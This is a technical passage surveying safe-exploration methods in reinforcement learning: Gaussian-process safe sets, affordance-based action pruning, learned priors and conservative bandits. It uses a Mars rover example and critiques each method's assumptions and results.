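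Another test used film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, but the fourth choice of GP-UCB, an optimistic algorithm with no safety limit, scored below it. A further test used measurements of muscle activity from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a poor electrode configuration is often painful. In both tests, GP-UCB quickly violated the threshold, while SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and only rarely made unsafe choices. In a clinic, even rare unsafe choices would cause some patients pain.

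Sui and colleagues mention that the algorithm can work without the Lipschitz constant by certifying a setting as safe whenever that setting's own lower bound is above the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses this version to tune the controllers of small flying robots. This version still assumes smoothness through the Gaussian process, whose settings determine how far the algorithm may extrapolate from each measurement.

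### Reaching a state and leaving it again

SafeOpt can jump from one setting to any other, while a rover has to drive through the cells in between. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to tasks with states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. A new state has to pass three tests to join the safe set:

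1. The lower bound at a state already in the set certifies the new one as safe.
2. The agent can reach the new state from the set in a single action.
3. From the new state, the agent can get back to the set by passing only through certified states.

If $S_t$ contains the states that pass the first test and $\hat{S}_t$ is the safe set, the rule is

$$\hat{S}_t = \left\{ s \in S_t \;:\; s \in R^{\text{reach}}(\hat{S}_{t-1}) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat{S}_{t-1}) \right\}$$

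The algorithm computes the returnable states, $\bar{R}^{\text{ret}}$, by working backwards from the old safe set. It adds every certified state that has an action leading into the set, then repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add.

Suppose a flat shelf lies partway down the crater wall. The rover can drive down onto it without tipping over, but the way back up is too steep. The shelf passes the first two tests but fails the third, so the rover stays above. The danger here depends on the direction of travel as well as the place. Turchetta and colleagues handle this by treating each action as an extra state with its own safety value.

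SafeMDP then repeatedly picks the most uncertain expander, drives there by the shortest path inside the safe set, takes a measurement, and updates all the bounds. It stops when no expander is more uncertain than a chosen tolerance. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has found every state it could safely reach, to within that tolerance. Moldovan and Abbeel's method has no such exploration guarantee, but it can handle unknown transitions, which SafeMDP can't.

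Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 120 by 70 meter area of Mars with a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. Each algorithm ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and kept out of the crater. Removing parts of it showed what each one contributes:

- Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target.
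- Without the safety threshold, it drove over the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move.
- Without the search for expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.

The settings in this test were much less cautious than those in the proof. For the guarantee to hold, the confidence intervals need

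$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about it. After 100 measurements with $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 132,000 even if $\gamma_t$ is only 1. Each interval would then extend more than 360 standard deviations to either side, and the rover would hardly ever certify a new cell. Turchetta and colleagues instead set $\beta_t$ to 2, or 1.4 standard deviations. If the Gaussian process is accurate, a cell's true safety lies below such an interval about 8% of the time. They also used the Gaussian process alone to certify cells, as the quadrotor method does, and tuned its settings to get both safety and good coverage. A rover on unknown terrain would have no such opportunity to tune.

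They describe the looser setting as a safety guarantee for each round rather than for the whole run, and say that Moldovan and Abbeel made the same choice. Under such a guarantee, a rover that took the full 2% risk allowed in each of 50 rounds would have only about a 36% chance of avoiding disaster.

### Collecting reward inside the safe set

SafeMDP learns which states are safe but ignores reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduced SNO-MDP, which adds a second phase to seek reward. The agent first expands its safe set as SafeMDP does, using pessimistic estimates of safety. It then stays inside that set and explores optimistically, valuing each state at the upper confidence bound on its reward. This optimism is much less dangerous once the agent has ruled out the unsafe states.

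This combination would suit the rover. If every cell in the row one step back from the edge has a lower bound of 1.5, the rover can drive along that row and certify the whole route beside the crater as safe. It can then take the 10-point route without falling first. The detour rover also avoided falls, but it earned only 4 points a trip.

Exploring every safe state before collecting reward can waste a lot of time, so Wachi and Sui added a test for stopping early. Besides the certified set, the agent keeps an optimistic set of states that might still turn out to be safe. It then plans as if each certified state had the lowest reward consistent with the data and each uncertified state in the optimistic set had the highest. If the best plan still stays inside the certified set, expanding that set further can't help, and the agent moves on to collecting reward. Wachi and Sui prove that, with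 high probability, the agent still ends up close to the best safe policy. A more practical version also considers how likely each uncertified state is to be safe, but it loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

The algorithms were tested on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 25 degrees counted as unsafe. Rewards are expressed as fractions of what an agent could earn if it knew all the rewards and dangers in advance.

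| Algorithm | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, full mapping first | 0.49 | 0 |
| Earlier method that balanced reward and safety | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with the early-stopping test | 0.78 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with the practical test | 0.81 | 0 |

No algorithm took an unsafe action, so the comparison is only about efficiency. The gain from 0.49 to 0.78 came from not mapping safe areas that couldn't improve the result. As in the SafeMDP test, $\beta_t$ was fixed at 2, far below the value the proof requires.

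### A cheaper way to certify

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. The cost of a standard update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements:

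$$\hat{m}(s) = \frac{\sum_\tau K(s,s_\tau)\, y_\tau}{\sum_\tau K(s,s_\tau)}$$

Here $y_\tau$ is the measurement taken in state $s_\tau$, and the weight $K$ is zero beyond a chosen distance $\lambda$. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, stores the two sums for every cell, and a third for the confidence interval. A new measurement changes these sums only in cells within $\lambda$, so the time an update takes doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

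The rest is much like SNO-MDP, with optimistic and pessimistic safe sets, tests of whether the agent can reach a state and return from it, and a separate phase for optimizing reward. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and that it eventually comes close to the best policy within the safe set. The proof assumes that the Lipschitz constant and the transitions are known.

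In the experiments, all measurements within $\lambda$ count equally. With $n$ of them near a cell, the margin of error is

$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+n}}{n}\sqrt{2 \ln\left(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+n}\right)}$$

where $\sigma$ limits the noise and $|S|$ is the number of states. The second term shrinks as data come in, but the first never does, because an average over neighboring cells may differ from the value in the middle. With the settings used for a 40 by 40 grid on Mars, the margin is 0.146 after ten measurements and 0.101 after 100, and it can't fall below 0.08. Safety there is the negative tangent of the slope, and the limit is 29 degrees. For a cell's own lower bound to clear that limit, the nearby slopes have to average about 22 degrees or less after ten measurements, and about 24 after 100. This caution is the reason CoLSAFE-MDP needs more measurements than SNO-MDP.

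On Mars terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. But the 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of them were unsafe, so 1,979 can't be the number of distinct safe cells. If 674 is right, even a perfect algorithm could have found only about twice as many. The speed comparison doesn't depend on this count.

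SNO-MDP's violation is consistent with its proof, which allows a small chance of failure and requires particular settings. Murali and colleagues had to change the published settings to reproduce SNO-MDP's earlier results. Their own guarantee may not cover the Mars test either. They took the Lipschitz constant of 0.08 from an experiment on random grids, and it implies that level ground can't become an unsafe slope in fewer than seven cells. If the terrain is rougher than that, their method avoided violations partly by luck.

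### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

In SafeMDP and its successors, the agent knows where each action leads but has to discover which states are safe. In many other tasks, the agent knows which states are safe but not where its actions lead. For example, a driver on ice knows that the car must not hit the wall, but not how far it will slide. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) studied this case in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* and asked how large the safe region can become.

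Their agent has an uncertain model $\hat{f}$, which lists every state that might follow from action $u$ in state $x$. It may act only inside a feasible zone $Z$, a set of state-action pairs. All the states in the zone must satisfy the safety constraint, and each pair must also meet the condition

$$\hat{f}(x,u) \subseteq \text{proj}(Z)$$

where $\text{proj}(Z)$ is the set of states that have at least one permitted action. Suppose a command might move the rover one cell or two. The agent may use it only if both cells are safe and each of them offers another permitted command. This requirement guarantees that the agent can stay safe forever, although, unlike SafeMDP's return test, it doesn't guarantee a way back.

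Yang and colleagues' method, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps. It computes the largest feasible zone for the current model, then uses data from inside that zone to remove impossible outcomes from the model. A Lipschitz constant $L$ lets it remove some outcomes of actions outside the zone without testing those actions. Suppose the data show exactly where a command takes the rover on one slope, another slope differs from the first by one unit, and $L$ is 1.5. The same command on the second slope must then take the rover to within 1.5 units of where it ended up on the first. With fewer possible outcomes, the zone can grow and supply more data.

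The process ends in an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and data from the zone can't improve the model further. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it also rule out some possibilities outside it, so some assumption of continuity is necessary. At the equilibrium, there may still be safe actions outside the zone, but the agent can't show that they are safe.

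Finding the best model is also NP-hard, so the tests used an approximation. In three small simulated tasks, the agent broke no constraints. The table compares its final zone with the largest one it could have had with perfect knowledge.

| Task | Rounds | Share of the largest zone |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a mass along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Steering a unicycle past an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

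The first task also shows how sensitive the method is to the Lipschitz constant, whose true value was 1.73. With an assumed value of 1.90, the agent still found all of the zone, but at 2.00, an overestimate of 16%, it found only about 1% of the zone. An underestimate would have voided the safety guarantee. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration succeeds, without going below the true constant. That is hard to do when the true constant is unknown, because the procedure gives the designer no way to know when to stop lowering the value.

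The agent also needed some reliable knowledge at the start. In the default version of this task, its model was exact in a small area around the resting position. When the agent instead had exact knowledge of only a single state and action, its final share was 0.04%.

An agent can also extrapolate through exploration by analogy, in which the designers tell it which actions in which states have similar effects, however far apart the states are. A rover that has tested its brakes many times on harmless gravel could then use the results to predict how it will stop on gravel beside a crater. This can work even when outcomes are random, but a false analogy is as dangerous as a Lipschitz constant that is too low. If the gravel near the crater is looser, the rover will slide further than its certificate allows.

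Moldovan and Abbeel's approach represents unknown transitions with the agent's belief, which starts from a prior, the probabilities the agent assigns before it has any data. In one of their grid worlds, the agent can always drive down but can climb only one level at a time, and each unseen square is equally likely to have any of five heights. For one move east, only one of the five heights would leave the agent without a way back, so the move counts as 80% safe. If the prior gave that height a probability of one half, the same move would count as 50% safe. If the required chance of return were 75%, an exact calculation would allow the move under the first prior but not the second.

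The real risk is the same in both cases. If the second prior is accurate, an agent using the first will accept what it calculates as a 20% chance of getting stranded when the true chance is 50%. For Mars, Moldovan and Abbeel based the prior on satellite measurements of the terrain, so it at least rested on evidence collected without risk to the rover.

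## Affordances and the pruning of actions, from 2014

A safe set applies to only one map, so a rover that has certified the ground around one crater has to start again from a small seed set at the next site. People can reuse such knowledge in new places because they judge what they can do by the kind of situation they are in. In 1977 the psychologist James Gibson called these possibilities for action affordances. An affordance depends on the agent as well as the place. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of water, which affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Objects that look different can share an affordance, since a seat is anything a person can sit on, whatever its shape or color.

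In an MDP, an affordance is a set of state-action pairs. The agent considers only the pairs in the set and prunes the rest without trying them. Some methods keep an action because it is likely to help, and others because it will have its intended effect, but an action can meet either criterion and still be unsafe.

### Rules for kinds of situation

In 2014, Abel, Barth-Maron and colleagues, in *Affordance-Aware Planning*, wrote an affordance as a rule,

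$$\langle p, g \rangle \mapsto A'$$

where $p$ is a condition on the state, $g$ is a type of goal, and $A'$ is the set of actions worth considering when both apply. They tested such rules in Minecraft, a game whose world consists of blocks that the player can place and destroy. If the agent wants to reach a certain place, one expert rule suggests placing a block or jumping near a trench, and another suggests destroying blocks near a wall. The planner collects the actions from every rule that applies and ignores all others. The rules refer to trenches and walls instead of coordinates, so they work on maps of any size.

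Abel, Hershkowitz and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Based Action Priors*, showed how an agent could learn such rules from small tasks that it had already solved. For each action $a_i$, the agent estimates the probability that $a_i$ is among the best actions, given a list of yes-or-no features $\phi_j$. Each feature is 1 when a particular condition and goal both apply. The estimate starts from two fractions:

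$$\Pr(a_i) = \frac{C(a_i)}{C(a_i) + C(\bar{a}_i)} \qquad \Pr(\phi_j \mid a_i) = \frac{C(\phi_j, a_i)}{C(a_i)}$$

Here $C(a_i)$ is the number of training states in which $a_i$ was a best action, $C(\bar{a}_i)$ is the number in which it wasn't, and $C(\phi_j, a_i)$ is the number in which $a_i$ was a best action and feature $\phi_j$ was on. Bayes' rule combines the fractions, under the simplifying assumption that the features are independent of one another given whether the action is best. The planner then prunes every action whose probability is below $0.2/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With the nine actions in Minecraft, the threshold is about 2.2%.

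Suppose an agent is trying to smelt gold, and the only feature is whether it is looking at gold ore. Destroying a block was the best action in 100 of 1,000 training states. The agent was looking at ore in 95 of those 100 states and in 45 of the other 900. When the agent is looking at ore, the probability that destroying a block is best is therefore 95/140, or 68%. When it isn't, the probability is 5/860, or 0.6%. The planner prunes the action in that case, even though it was best in five of those 860 states.

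Abel and colleagues trained the agent on 100 small worlds with up to 10,000 states each, then tested it on 100 new worlds with between 50,000 and a million states each. The agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for a step into lava. The table gives the average planning time and the average reward of the plan.

| Task | No rules | Expert rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 17.6 s, −6.5 | 31.9 s, −6.5 | 33.1 s, −12.7 |
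| Smelting gold | 45.1 s, −8.6 | 72.6 s, −8.6 | 7.5 s, −9.8 |
| Getting past a wall | 68.7 s, −56.0 | 96.5 s, −34.5 | 80.5 s, −15.8 |
| Crossing a trench | 53.1 s, −8.1 | 35.9 s, −8.2 | 57.9 s, −8.7 |
| Crossing a plain | 877.0 s, −82.6 | 505.3 s, −44.9 | 246.0 s, −7.8 |

The learned rules saved time in only two of the five tasks, but the times are unreliable because the computers differed in speed, and checking the conditions in every state also took time. The number of times the planner recalculated a state's value is a better measure, and the learned rules cut it by 26% to 91% in every task. They also led to much better plans for the wall and the plain, where the planner without rules often ran out of its 1,000 allowed trial runs. In the mining task, the plans incurred about twice the total penalty because the rules sometimes pruned the destroy action when it was the best one.

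The gain was larger for a kitchen robot that had to choose helpful actions for a person baking brownies, a task with about 47 million states. The expert rules called for a whisk only with the wet ingredients, for example. With the rules, planning for the dry ingredients took 10.1 seconds instead of 56.0, and the plan's penalty was 6.5 points instead of 123.1. Without them, the planner used nearly all its allowed computation on every part of the recipe and still found only very poor plans.

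The 2015 expert rules can only add actions to the list, so a rule that suggests turning when there is lava straight ahead does not rule out moving forward. Another rule suggests moving forward whenever the agent faces its goal, so if the goal lies beyond the lava, the list also includes the step into the lava. The planner can still reject that step because it takes the penalty for lava into account, and any falls during planning are simulated. A rover that used the same list while learning from real trials would not have the penalty in advance, and its falls would be real.

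### Intents and partial models

Whether an action is relevant depends on the goal. Khetarpal and colleagues define affordances without reference to any goal or reward, by asking only whether an action does what it is meant to do. An intent $I_a$ gives, for each state, the probabilities of the next states that action $a$ is supposed to produce. The action satisfies its intent in state $s$ to degree $\epsilon$ if

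$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left| I_a(s' \mid s) - P(s' \mid s,a) \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $P$ gives the true probabilities. The affordance is the set of state-action pairs that pass this test.

Suppose the intent of the rover's move east is to end up one cell further east. On firm ground the move works 95% of the time, so the left-hand side is 0.05. On sand it works 60% of the time, which gives 0.4, and against a boulder it never works, which gives 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the affordance contains only the move on firm ground.

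By design, the definition does not depend on whether the result is desirable. In Khetarpal and colleagues' example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that should be going to bed. The same affordances can therefore be used with many rewards.

Once it has an affordance, the agent can plan with a partial model, which covers only the pairs in the set and treats all others as impossible. The simplest version uses the intents themselves in place of the true probabilities. Compared with the best policy, the resulting plan loses at most

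$$\frac{2\epsilon\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest total difference between intended and true probabilities for any pair, without the factor of one half. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards up to 1, no policy can be worth more than 10 points. If moves fail 1% of the time, the total difference is 0.02 and the bound is 3.6 points. If they fail 3% of the time, the bound is 10.8 and guarantees nothing.

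An agent can instead estimate the partial model from data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss is then at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{AF}|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the amount of data, $|\mathcal{AF}|$ is the number of pairs in the affordance, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal. This second number is why pruning helps so much. With 100 states and four actions there are $4^{100}$ possible policies, while with two actions per state there are $2^{100}$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm falls from about 148 to 78, so the agent needs about 47% less data to reach the same statistical error.

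For a given set of intents, a stricter $\epsilon$ shrinks both terms, and neither term accounts for good actions that the affordance leaves out, so the formula seems to favor the smallest possible affordance. Suppose all the rover's moves work as intended, except that the designers specified the wrong intent for driving north, so no move north passes the test. The threshold $\epsilon$ can be 0, and enough data brings the other term close to 0, but the rover still can't take any route that goes north. The bound can therefore hold only if the affordance contains a nearly optimal policy, or if $\epsilon$ also counts the mismatch on the excluded pairs, as it does in the first bound.

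In a 19×19 maze with unreliable moves, Khetarpal and colleagues gave an agent between 25 and 200 short random trajectories to learn from. An affordance of intermediate size led to the smallest loss, because larger ones left too many transitions to estimate and smaller ones excluded too many useful moves. As the data increased, larger affordances became better. This suggests pruning heavily at first and restoring actions later, which is hard to do if the pruned actions never generate any data.

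Khetarpal and colleagues also trained a network to predict which moves would achieve their intents in a square box with a wall across it. A second network, the partial model, learned to predict the results of only those moves. For a leftward jump longer than any in the training data, the partial model gave reasonable predictions in all five runs, while an ordinary model did so in one of five. For a long jump into the wall, the ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through it, but the first network had already excluded that move from the partial model. It had learned to do so from random moves, many of them into the wall.

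### Learning what to leave out

In the text adventure game Zork, the player types commands, and most of the possible commands achieve nothing. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, built an agent that learns which ones to drop. After each command, the game's reply provides an elimination signal, which is 1 if the command was invalid ("There are no trees to climb") and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to predict this signal from a list of numbers $x(s)$ that describes the state, and it eliminates action $a$ if

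$$\hat{\theta}_a^{\top} x(s) - \sqrt{\beta\, x(s)^{\top} V_a^{-1} x(s)} > \ell$$

The first term is the predicted signal. The square root is its margin of error, which shrinks as the agent tries the action in similar states, and $\ell$ is the highest average signal that a valid action can have. The agent drops an action only if even the low end of its estimate is above $\ell$. If the signal depends on $x(s)$ in this simple way and the margins are wide enough, the agent probably never drops a valid action.

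Learning which commands are useless from reward alone would take far longer, because a useless command wastes only one step. At a discount factor of 0.99, Zahavy and colleagues calculate that ruling out one useless command in one state could take on the order of $10^{10}$ samples. In the full game, their agent reached 39 points with a list of 131 commands, while an earlier program with about 150 reached 13.5. With 1,227 commands it reached 16, compared with 8.8 for an earlier program that had about 500. The maximum score is 350, so these agents still got through very little of the game.

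The signal arrives only after the agent has tried the command. Zahavy and colleagues limit the number of tries of an invalid action to

$$\frac{4\beta}{(u-\ell)^2} + 1$$

where $u$ is the lowest average signal for invalid actions. With their settings of $\beta = 0.5$ and $\ell = 0.6$, and a signal that never misses an invalid command, this allows about 13 tries, which is a small price in a text game but not beside a crater.

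An agent can use solutions to earlier tasks to rule out actions before its first trial on a new one. In a 2005 method by Sherstov and Stone, the agent dropped every action that had not been best in any previous task. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (Biza, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated arm that stacks blocks. The arm can pick up or put down a block at any pixel of its camera image, so it has thousands of possible actions, and usually only a handful of them help. Biza and colleagues first solved some of their 16 tasks by imitation, then trained a network to predict which actions those solutions would take. On a new task, the arm explores at random among the actions whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. A low threshold worked much better than a high one. The training data marked only one best action per task, so a high threshold would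 also have removed many equally good ones.

Pruning can also make tree search possible where an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force on a joint. *GrASP* (Veeriah, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to propose a few actions for each state. With four proposals at each of two steps, the search compares only 16 sequences. During training, the method adjusts each proposal to raise the estimated value of the plan. In eight of nine control tasks, the best versions learned faster or performed better at the end of training than TD3, a standard algorithm that doesn't plan. The benefit of using several proposals was less clear, since four proposals ended better than a single proposal in four of the tasks and worse in three.

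In another test, a simulated robot had to collect three apples and avoid five bombs. It learned to propose routes that led to apples and missed the bombs. It earned 1 point for an apple and 0 for a bomb, so there was no penalty for setting off bombs.

### When pruning keeps the best policy

The mining result and Biza and colleagues' threshold both show that pruning can remove good actions. Chen gives an exact condition under which a restriction leaves the learning result unchanged. Permitted action sequences cover the environment if, for every non-goal state and every action, some permitted sequence reaches that state and allows that action next. Chen proves that every state-action pair keeps a nonzero chance of being visited if and only if the permitted sequences cover the environment.

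A fixed ban on an action in a particular state always fails this test, but Chen's rule against moving right twice in a row on a 4×4 grid passes. Checking a rule in advance requires a complete map and actions whose outcomes are certain. Chen suggests that a teacher with such a map could use the test before restricting what a student agent may try.

The condition is stricter than necessary if the designers only want to keep the best policy. The rover's 10-point route never goes south, so banning the southward step from every cell along the edge would keep that route available but fail Chen's test. Zahavy and colleagues prove a weaker result that fits this case. Q-learning still finds the correct values of the remaining actions if the agent keeps trying them and no optimal policy uses the eliminated ones.

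Chen's condition is the wrong goal for safety. To cover the map, the rules would have to let the rover drive into the crater from every cell along the edge, at least when it arrived by certain routes. Designers who want to rule out the fall completely have to accept that the rover will never learn the value of that step and will miss a 500-point sample if there is one at the bottom.

### Learned warnings

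Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used earlier tasks to find out what to avoid. For each solved task $i$, they measure how far an action falls short of the best one:

$$w_i(s,a) = \left| \frac{Q_i^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')} \right|$$

The method marks the actions that score badly on average and do so consistently across the tasks. It infers the penalties these actions must have carried and uses those penalties to learn a separate set of values, the prior. When the agent explores in a new task, it rejects any action whose prior value is below the average for that state and draws another. It applies this check with probability $\rho = 0.95$.

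Compared with epsilon-greedy exploration, the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C - U)}{|A| - U}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $U$ is the number of unsafe ones in the state, and $C$ measures how reliably the prior recognizes unsafe actions. For the rover on the crater's edge, $|A| = 4$ and $U = 1$. With a perfect prior the factor is 0.05, so the 22 falls in 100 trips drop to about one. If the prior misses a tenth of the unsafe actions, the factor is 0.18 and the rover falls about four times. Even the perfect prior lets some falls through, because Karimpanal and colleagues keep $\rho$ below 1 so that the agent can still try everything.

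One test used a 21×24 grid where the agent had already learned routes to four goals. Most of the marked actions were moves into walls, and on the way to a fifth goal the agent had fewer collisions and earned more reward than one without the prior. Priors also reduced accidents in two harder simulations. In one of these, the version of PPO with an adjustable penalty was much safer still, but it had direct access to the safety signal, which the prior did not use. Changing the map weakened the benefit. The old prior gave the agent a head start on three altered maps, but it was slightly worse than no prior on a fourth, where most of the obstacles had moved two cells up and two to the right.

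The agent learned its first four routes without a prior, so it collided many times before the safer phase began. That may be worthwhile for a robot that bumps into furniture and has hundreds of tasks ahead of it, but not for a rover beside a crater, where one mistake could destroy it.

Ye, Sandoval and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios*, assumed that a list of warnings about actions that lead to failure was available from the start. A simulated arm has to wipe a table with a cup on it. It fails if it breaks the cup or gets into a state from which it can't finish, for example by trying to wipe while its gripper is full. The arm skips the actions on the list when it explores. On a table six cells long, the ordinary agent hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps, while the agent with warnings reached an average reward of 0.75 out of 1.

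Ye and colleagues generated the warnings artificially, with 90% accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show that a robot could obtain warnings that accurate. They also measured reward without counting broken cups. If the list misses one dangerous action in ten and the arm is about to take ten different dangerous actions, the chance that the list will stop all of them is only 35%.

Newer robots predict affordances from images. In *Manipulate-to-Navigate* (2025), a large pretrained vision model identifies what a robot could do with the objects in view, and the robot uses this information in its value estimates. Exploration remains epsilon-greedy, so the method doesn't restrict the robot's trials as Ye and colleagues' warnings do. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to guide what the agent tries. *AffordanceWAM* (2026) uses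 affordances to let robots learn from videos of people. One of its benchmarks measures success by how many of five tasks the robot completes in a row, which doesn't account for damage such as a broken cup. Homes are often cluttered and unfamiliar to the robot, and affordance predictions can be unreliable in such settings, according to the survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025).

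### A move that works and a move that is missing

Even an accurate affordance can include a disastrous action. The rover's step south into the crater always takes it exactly one cell south. If the intent is to move one cell south, the step satisfies it to degree 0, and the affordance includes the step at any threshold. The same affordance excludes driving into a boulder, although that would only scratch the rover's paint. The designers could exclude the crater by changing the intent to "one cell south, on firm ground", but they would have to know which ground is firm or have a classifier they trust to identify it.

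Judging actions by usefulness has the same weakness. If there were a 500-point sample in the crater, the southward step would be among the best actions in the training worlds, so Abel and colleagues' counting rule would learn to recommend it.

Pruning can also remove the one action that would have prevented harm. Suppose a rover steers like a car and trains on open ground, where reversing is the best action in only five of 1,000 states. That is 0.5%, below the 2.2% threshold, so the planner prunes it. The rover then drives onto a narrow ledge above the crater, where the path ahead has collapsed and any turn would tip it over. Reversing is the only way out, but the planner can no longer choose it.

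Karimpanal and colleagues write that wrongly marking a safe action as unsafe only slows learning, but that isn't true on the ledge. Their method skips the check 5% of the time, which would give the rover a chance to take the safe action but also lets it drive into the crater. Khetarpal and colleagues assume that every state has at least one permitted action, but on the ledge that action could be driving forward. Chen allows for a state with no permitted actions, where the agent stops and its behavior still counts as meeting the specification, even though stopping is dangerous on a ledge that is giving way.

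The designers can prevent this by checking the pruned list against the map before the rover sets out. The return test that Turchetta and colleagues used for safe sets would keep the rover off the ledge if it counted only the actions still on the list, because those actions give the rover no way back from it.

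## Confidence bounds used for caution, from 2016

Pruning doesn't determine how often an agent can safely try the uncertain actions that remain. Many agents replace a policy that already works, such as a company's current web page or a hand-written helicopter controller. From 2016, researchers used such a baseline policy, which they trusted to be acceptable, to limit exploration. Their agents still find promising actions with upper confidence bounds, as UCB1 does. Before trying an action, they use a pessimistic bound to check that performance would stay acceptable relative to the baseline even if the action turned out as badly as is plausible given the data.

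### Handing back control in unfamiliar states

Work that first appeared in 2012 used a simpler test. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, judged a state by its distance from states the agent already knew. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, stores cases, each a state $s_i$ with an action to take there. It counts a new state $s$ as known if

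$$\min_i d(s, s_i) \le \theta$$

where $d$ is distance and $\theta$ is a threshold the designer chooses. In a known state, the agent takes the nearest stored action with a small random change. In an unknown state, the baseline policy takes control until the agent is back on known ground. The designer sets the typical size of the random changes. At zero the agent only repeats what it has copied from the baseline, and larger changes take it further into unknown territory.

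The handover also helps the agent copy the baseline in the first place. In a helicopter task, García and Fernández stored every state and action from 100 episodes, about 600,000 cases. A program that always used the nearest case kept crashing because its small copying errors added up until the helicopter reached states unlike any stored. PI-SRL therefore calls the baseline in such states and stores the baseline's actions.

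Distance measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is. Suppose the rover beside the crater has stored every cell along the edge and $\theta$ is 1.2 cells. Every crater cell next to the edge then counts as known, although the rover has never entered one. García and Fernández assume that no known state is an accident, that nearby states call for similar actions, and that similar actions have similar effects. A sharp edge breaks all of these assumptions. PI-SRL also provides no probabilities, so the designer can't say how many accidents a given setting will cause.

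### An exploration budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They write this as a condition on a slot-machine problem:

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_t \ge t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the baseline action, $x_s$ is the average reward of the action chosen at step $s$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction the company is willing to lose.

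Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per step and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Over 200 steps the baseline would earn 100, so the agent must earn at least 90. It can do that with 180 baseline steps, which leaves at most 20 exploratory steps that earn nothing. It can't take all 20 at the start, because the condition applies at every step. Each baseline step adds 0.05 to the agent's margin above the required total and each step that earns nothing subtracts 0.45, so the agent must take nine baseline steps before each step that earns nothing.

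One of those 20 steps may still be catastrophic. A trial page that published the customers' card numbers would add nothing to the sum, the same as a page nobody clicked on.

The agent doesn't know the true averages, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with bounds. It picks the action $J_t$ with the highest upper bound and then calculates a cautious estimate of its budget:

$$B_t = \ell(J_t) + \ell(a_1) + \dots + \ell(a_{t-1}) - t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0$$

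where $a_s$ is the action taken at step $s$, and $\ell(a)$ is the current lower bound on the average reward of action $a$, which is never below zero. If $B_t$ is at least zero, the agent takes $J_t$. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.

This method is very cautious at first. With four alternatives, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error and the simpler of the two margins that Wu and colleagues give, an alternative with an average reward of 0.6 has a lower bound of zero for about 140 trials. During that time, the agent budgets for each trial as if it had given no reward. The bound passes 0.45 after about 3,100 trials, and from then on trying the action no longer uses up the budget. The sum also applies current bounds to past steps, so the budget recovers as the agent learns that its earlier trials were better than it had assumed.

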